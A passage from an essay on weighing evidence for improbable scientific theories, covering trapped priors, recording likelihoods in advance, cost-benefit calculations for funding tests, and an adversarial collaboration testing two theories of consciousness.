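Members of the public may have a different problem. Thompson and Radell (2021), in *Acceptance of anomalous research findings*, gave 600 people a short news article about a new psychotherapy for weight loss. The therapy was either cognitive behavioural therapy, which can help people lose weight, or an invented "psychic reinforcement therapy" that supposedly sent helpful messages directly into the dieter's mind. The article said that the study was still in progress, reported a positive result, or reported the result along with the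 researchers' comments on how plausible it was. One hundred people read each of the six versions and then estimated the chance that the therapy worked.

| Article | Cognitive behavioural therapy | Psychic therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Study in progress | 53.8% | 47.8% |
| Positive result | 69.2% | 63.1% |
| Positive result with comments | 66.6% | 48.5% |

Thompson and Radell conclude that people may misread research partly because they don't appreciate the importance of plausibility. The first two rows suggest a more specific explanation. For both therapies, the positive result multiplied the odds implied by the average estimate by about 1.9. This calculation is rough because the averages come from different groups of people. Still, readers seem to have treated identical findings as equally strong evidence, as Bayes' rule requires. Their mistake was thinking that psychic therapy had nearly an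 even chance of working before they saw any results.

After readers saw the researchers' comments that psychic therapy had no sound scientific basis and that the result was probably a fluke, the average chance they gave it returned almost exactly to where it was without any result. The first comment is about the prior, and the second is about what to conclude from the evidence. Because readers saw both together, we can't tell whether they lowered the prior, dismissed the evidence or accepted the researchers' conclusion. Many still gave psychic therapy a 50% chance or higher. Experience with statistics made no clear difference, but belief in psychic phenomena did.

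### Zero priors and trapped priors

Evidence can raise even a very low prior, unless that prior is exactly zero. Someone with a prior of one in a million would reach even odds after six independent results, each ten times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false.

Few people would say that their prior is zero, but some behave as though it were. Alexander uses the term "trapped prior" for a belief that can't change because it controls how a person experiences new evidence. His main example is a phobia of dogs. A therapist might lock a patient in a room with a friendly Rottweiler to show that the dog is safe, but the patient is so frightened that the experience becomes one more reason to fear dogs. Alexander thinks such priors can probably change, but only with more evidence than people ordinarily encounter.

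Something similar can happen without fear. *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) models people who interpret an ambiguous result in light of their current belief, then update on that interpretation as if it were the evidence. Suppose five studies are so ambiguous that each has a true likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it should not change anyone's odds. One reader starts by giving a theory a probability of 1 in 3, interprets each study as mildly negative and halves the odds each time. Another starts at 2 in 3, interprets each study as mildly positive and doubles the odds each time. After all five studies, the first reader's odds are 1 to 64 and the second's are 64 to 1.

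Fryer and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which people interpreted research summaries about climate change and the death penalty, and the results were consistent with the model. An earlier version of the paper, *Updating Beliefs with Ambiguous Evidence* (2013), explains that remembering only one's interpretation saves effort and can be the best strategy for people who care mainly about the near future. But people who do this lose the original evidence, so they can't reinterpret it if they later change their minds.

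We can tell a low prior from a refusal to update by asking what result would bring the theory to even odds. A sceptic of the sea slug experiment might ask for several independent experiments in which nobody shocked the donors, which is demanding but feasible. If the sceptic can't name any result, or adds a new condition whenever researchers meet the last one, the stated prior isn't the real reason for rejecting the theory.

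### Applying the same scrutiny to every result

In *Addendum on Statistical Inference and ESP*, a note to his probability textbook, the computer scientist Ernest Davis argues that if weighing results against a prior is the correct method, people can't reserve it for experiments they find questionable. Every paper with a statistical analysis would have to estimate the prior probability of its conclusion and justify the estimate.

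Davis doubts that this could work. Important papers are usually somewhat surprising, so their conclusions would need low priors, but not so low that the data couldn't support them. If a reviewer considered a conclusion immensely unlikely, the authors would have no clear way to show that this judgment was unreasonable. A prior is also hard to estimate once the results are known. Davis asks what probability would have been reasonable, before Stanley Milgram's experiments, for the claim that people would obey instructions to give others apparently painful electric shocks. He asks the same about the discovery that underfed mice live longer.

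Davis is right about consistency, but that doesn't mean every paper needs an official prior. Authors can report a likelihood ratio and the break-even point and leave the prior to their readers, who then have to treat welcome and unwelcome results alike. If seven animals per group is too few for a claim about RNA, it is also too few for an equally large effect that supports synaptic memory. The synaptic claim may still be more probable afterwards because its prior is higher. This rule would have cast doubt on the many small studies of depression genes, which fitted what researchers already expected.

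Priors are hard to judge in hindsight, which is one reason to record them earlier. Before Milgram's experiments, someone could have asked psychologists how many people would obey, much as Dreber and colleagues collected bets before the replications. Statisticians also use an interview method called prior elicitation to help experts express what they know as probabilities. Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues (2022), in *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference*, caution that the answers can reflect quirks of the expert or the interview.

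#### Writing down the likelihoods

Writing down a prior doesn't prevent double counting, because a reader can still change the likelihood ratio after seeing the result. The reader should therefore also write down beforehand how probable each outcome would be if the theory were true and if it were false. Suppose another laboratory plans to repeat the sea slug experiment. A reader gives memory transfer a prior of 1 in 1,000, and gives a positive result a probability of 50% if memory transfer is real and 5% if it isn't.

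| Outcome | Chance if the theory is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 50% | 5% | 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Negative | 50% | 95% | 0.53 | 1 in 1,900 |

The two posteriors, weighted by the probability of each outcome, average exactly 1 in 1,000, which is the prior. This must always be true, because nobody can reasonably expect an experiment to move their belief in a particular direction. A sceptic who says beforehand that a positive result would mean nothing is committed to a likelihood ratio of 1 for both outcomes, so they can't later cite a negative result as a refutation. Likewise, supporters who plan to blame a failure on the procedure can't count a success as evidence for the theory.

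Stating a belief in advance isn't enough to prevent bias in judging a study's methods. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to predict a study's result before reading the report. Participants still rated the methods more highly when the result matched their belief.

In one experiment MacCoun describes, Lord and colleagues removed the bias by asking people to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite. Telling them to be unbiased did not work. Readers can try this technique with any paper they have already finished. With a new paper, they can read the methods and write down the likelihoods before they look at the results. Journals can send reviewers the methods first for the same reason.

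## When an improbable theory is still worth testing

A reader who weighs all the evidence fairly may conclude that a fringe theory has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. Whether a laboratory should test the theory also depends on how much the test costs and how valuable a discovery would be.

### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. To accept a theory is to treat it "as if it were true" (quoted in Fischer, *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*). To pursue it is only to spend effort developing and testing it. Another philosopher, Peter Achinstein, says that people can pursue a hypothesis without believing it or even thinking it probable (cited in Duerr and Fischer, 2025, *Rationally warranted promise*). For example, many chemists used John Dalton's atomic theory in their research for much of the 19th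 century but were reluctant to accept it (Whitt, 2023, *Theory Pursuit*).

A theory's probability still matters when deciding whether to pursue it. The philosopher Charles Peirce pointed out that there are many hypotheses, but checking each one takes time, energy and money. Duerr and Fischer therefore compare research to investment under uncertainty, where the expected gain depends on both how valuable success would be and how likely it is.

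They reject Laudan's own way of judging a theory's promise, by how fast it has recently been solving problems. General relativity made little progress between about 1925 and 1955, when few physicists worked on it, but it was still worth pursuing. A fringe theory may likewise progress slowly because few people work on it.

### Tolerance and its costs

Gradowski relies on a similar separation in her case for tolerating fringe theories. She takes tolerance to mean at least not interfering with research on a theory one doesn't endorse. A biologist could be practically certain that Pauling's triple-stranded DNA was wrong and still let a colleague work on it. Besides the argument from vindicated theories, she argues that public debunking makes a subject taboo, so that privately sympathetic experts keep quiet and trained scientists avoid working with the theory's supporters.

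Gradowski concedes that tolerance can do great harm. Thabo Mbeki's government in South Africa took seriously the theory that a virus does not cause AIDS. According to mainstream accounts, antiretroviral drugs might have saved hundreds of thousands of lives if the government had not done so. In Laudan's terms, its worst mistake was about which theory to accept. Researchers could have tested non-viral theories while doctors gave patients the drugs, because the case for treatment depended on what was probably true. But the distinction between testing a theory and accepting it is hard to maintain in practice. Gradowski thinks that tolerance may gradually lead to belief among scientists who assume that only one theory can be right, and she cites Mbeki as an example.

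Another objection is that money and laboratory time are limited. Gradowski replies that independent researchers usually pay for fringe research themselves, and that mainstream teams already waste resources by unknowingly repeating one another's unpublished failures. She also cites a 2023 study in *Nature* which found that research has become less likely to send science in new directions, and she blames intolerance for this change. The study found that scientists draw on a narrower range of past work, which could have many causes besides intolerance.

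Gradowski's reply about money works for tolerance in the minimal sense, since leaving people alone costs almost nothing. It doesn't show that a funder should pay for an experiment. She doubts that anyone could reliably compare costs and benefits for every fringe theory, but allows that it might be possible for a particular one.

### What a test has to be worth

Nyrup uses decision theory to turn Peirce's idea into formal models of which hypotheses deserve pursuit. In a simple calculation of this kind, suppose a theory has a prior of 1 in 1,000, and a $200,000 experiment has an 80% chance of detecting the effect if the theory is true. The chance of a true positive is 0.001 × 0.8, or 1 in 1,250. The experiment is worth its cost only if a true positive is worth more than $250 million ($200,000 × 1,250).

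This leaves out the cost of false positives. If a false theory has a 5% chance of passing, the experiment will produce about 62 false positives for every true one. Other laboratories will then spend money on follow-up experiments before they discover the mistake. The full calculation is:

break-even value = (cost of test + chance of a false positive × cost of chasing it) / chance of a true positive

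If following up a false positive costs $2 million, the break-even value rises from $250 million to $375 million. The table shows how the break-even value changes with the design of the test.

| Test | Cost | Power | False positive rate | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $200,000 | 80% | 5% | $375 million |
| Cheaper | $20,000 | 80% | 5% | $150 million |
| Cheaper but weak | $20,000 | 20% | 5% | $600 million |
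| More discriminating | $200,000 | 80% | 0.1% | $252 million |
| Cheaper and more discriminating | $20,000 | 80% | 0.1% | $27 million |

Using too few animals is a poor way to save money, because a weak test produces as many false positives as a strong one but fewer true positives. Testing in stages is a better way. A laboratory could run the $20,000 test with 80% power first, and pay for the discriminating $200,000 test only if the result is positive. If the two tests have independent errors, the break-even value is about $47 million, even though the laboratory will miss more true effects.

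The prior matters even more than the design. At a prior of 1 in 100, the original test breaks even if the discovery would be worth about $37 million. At 1 in 1,000,000, the discovery would have to be worth about $375 billion. Two people who agree that a theory is almost certainly false can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to fund a test of it.

An experiment can also be worth running for what it reveals about other questions. Duerr and Fischer give the example of the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists expected to learn a great deal whether or not they found the particle. Tests of fringe theories rarely offer this benefit, since a negative result mostly confirms what everyone already thought. The epothilone experiment was an exception, because anaesthetists would like to know whether anaesthetics act on microtubules even if the quantum theory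 is false. If that knowledge were worth $150,000, the original test's break-even value would fall from $375 million to about $187 million.

### Making a test discriminating

The false positive rate in these calculations includes positive results due to rival explanations, such as a stress signal in the RNA. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a signal if RNA does not carry memories. An experiment with shocked donors might then have an 80% chance of a positive result if the signal exists and a 1% chance otherwise. The overall false positive rate is (0.1 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.01), or about 9%, and nearly all of it comes from the stress signal. With 80% power, the likelihood ratio for a positive result is about 9.

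A discriminating test measures an outcome that the theory predicts and every serious rival makes improbable. For memory transfer, researchers could train half the donors to turn left in a maze and half to turn right, with the same rewards and stress. If RNA carries the memory, recipients should tend to turn the way their donors did. A stress signal might make recipients jumpier, but it shouldn't affect which way they turn. If a stress signal had only a 5% chance of producing a positive result under this design, the overall false positive rate would fall to 1.4% and the likelihood ratio would rise to 57.

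Researchers also need to state in advance which outcomes would count against the theory. Otherwise, if recipients turned the opposite way from their donors, a supporter might suggest that the RNA carries an aversion to the trained direction. Accepting either direction as a success would roughly double the theory's chance of passing the test by luck.

### Testing two theories of consciousness

Consciousness researchers recently tried to meet these standards in an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of two rival theories, integrated information theory and global workspace theory, designed an experiment together. Neither theory is fringe by the sociological measure, but the method would suit a fringe theory too.

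Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, describe predictions the group began working out in 2018. Leading supporters of both theories endorsed these predictions before anyone collected data. The protocol also separated possible failures that would count clearly against a theory from those that might come from limits of the equipment or analysis.

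*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 256 people, of whom 120 had functional MRI scans, 102 had recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. The participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and invented letters for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Researchers who favoured neither theory collected and analysed the data. For the scans and magnetic recordings, they used a third of the data to refine the analysis and the rest to test the predictions.

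The main disagreement was about location and timing. Integrated information theory's supporters expected the back of the brain to sustain a conscious image for as long as it lasts. Workspace theorists expected the prefrontal cortex, at the front, to respond briefly when the image appears and again when it disappears.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
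| Where can researchers detect what a person sees? | Mainly at the back, as predicted | Prefrontal activity revealed the type of image, but little or nothing about which way it faced |
| What happens while the image lasts? | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked its duration, as predicted | None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back synchronised only briefly, not throughout as predicted | The planned measure found no predicted link to the prefrontal cortex, but a later one did |

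The missing burst is strong evidence against the workspace theorists' account of how an image stays in consciousness. The researchers detected a strong response in the prefrontal cortex when the images appeared, and responses in visual areas when the images disappeared, so their equipment could probably have detected a second prefrontal burst. The missing synchrony is weaker evidence against integrated information theory, because only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

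The successful predictions support the theories less than they appear to, because almost any theory of vision predicts that the back of the brain, which contains the visual areas, holds information about what a person sees. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 review, concludes that neither theory's central prediction fully held up, and notes that other theories make some of the same predictions. The test therefore distinguished the two theories from each other better than it supported either one over other theories.

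Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. They acknowledge that they tested where each theory places consciousness in the brain, not the theory's mathematical or computational core, so supporters could change the location and keep the core. A later paper, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), sets out plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

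### The charge of pseudoscience

The 2023 letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience appeared before the journal published these results. Its signatories objected that the theory implies an inactive grid of logic gates could be conscious, perhaps more so than a human. They wanted a test of the whole theory, "not just some hand-picked auxiliary components" that many other theories share. They also worried that the theory could influence the treatment of coma patients and debates about abortion. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assess the charge, which more than 100 academics had by then supported, and look for lessons for the field in the dispute.

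The complaint about shared components is sound, and it applies equally to the theory that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules. It justifies giving integrated information theory little credit for predictions that its rivals share, but it does not justify calling it pseudoscience. Supporters of integrated information theory agreed in advance to a testable prediction about synchrony, which failed.

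The worry about coma patients and abortion is a reason to demand strong evidence before anyone bases medical or legal decisions on the theory. It doesn't affect whether the theory is true, and it has little bearing on whether researchers should test it. The signatories demanded better tests and said they did not think the theory decidedly lacked intellectual merit, but their use of the word "pseudoscience" in the letter could still discourage funders from paying for those tests.

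### Spreading research across a community

Some scientists in a field can reasonably test an idea that would be a poor choice for most of their colleagues. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued this with mathematical models in 1990. If every scientist works on the most probable theory, the last few to join add almost nothing, and some of them would contribute more by working on a less probable one.

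Suppose the accepted theory has a 90% chance of being true and a fringe theory has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If a theory is true, each scientist working on it has an independent 5% chance of proving it. If the accepted theory were true, 133 scientists working on it would almost certainly prove it, so a 134th would do slightly more good as the first person to work on the fringe theory. In a real field, though, that scientist would usually have better options, such as a neglected theory with a 1 in 20 chance of being true.

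The 134th scientist can move to the fringe theory even if everyone in the example, including that scientist, agrees that it is 99.9% likely to be false. The difficulty is giving someone a reason to move. Kitcher suggested that the desire for credit can spread scientists across theories, because a less crowded theory offers a better chance of being first. That might work for a moderately improbable theory, but not for this one. If 134 people equally share the credit for proving the accepted theory, each can expect about 134 times as much as someone working alone on the fringe theory, unless success there earns a much larger reward. A funder would probably have to pay someone to work on the fringe theory.

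Another philosopher, Kevin Zollman, modelled scientists who share their results and always use whichever of two methods currently seems better. Closely connected groups learned faster, but they were more likely to abandon the better method after unlucky early results. Zollman's example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Research on it mostly stopped after a large study in 1954 failed to find the bacteria, and revived only in the 1980s.

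In Zollman's model, a group can avoid this mistake if its members share fewer results or start with stubborn opinions, but if they do both, they can keep disagreeing for too long. Stubborn opinions help only because scientists in the model never work on a method they think is worse. Scientists who accept a grant to test an unlikely theory don't need stubborn opinions, because they have agreed to test it even if they doubt it. They may still find it hard to spend years on an idea they think is false, so many of the scientists who volunteer will be believers. A funder can allow for this by having someone else analyse the data, as the consciousness researchers did.

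A funder also has to decide when to stop. If the original $200,000 test were negative, the theory's probability would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,700, and the potential discovery would have to be worth about $1.8 billion to justify repeating the test. Gradowski wants a diversity of theories to last longer than this calculation would justify. In the podcast interview *BI 179 Laura Gradowski* (Brain Inspired, 2023), she says that the purpose of diversity is not just to make sure the one true theory is included, and that "pluralism is permanent". Scientists can accept that as a reason not to obstruct people who keep working on a theory after it fails good tests, but it is a much weaker reason to keep paying for their work.
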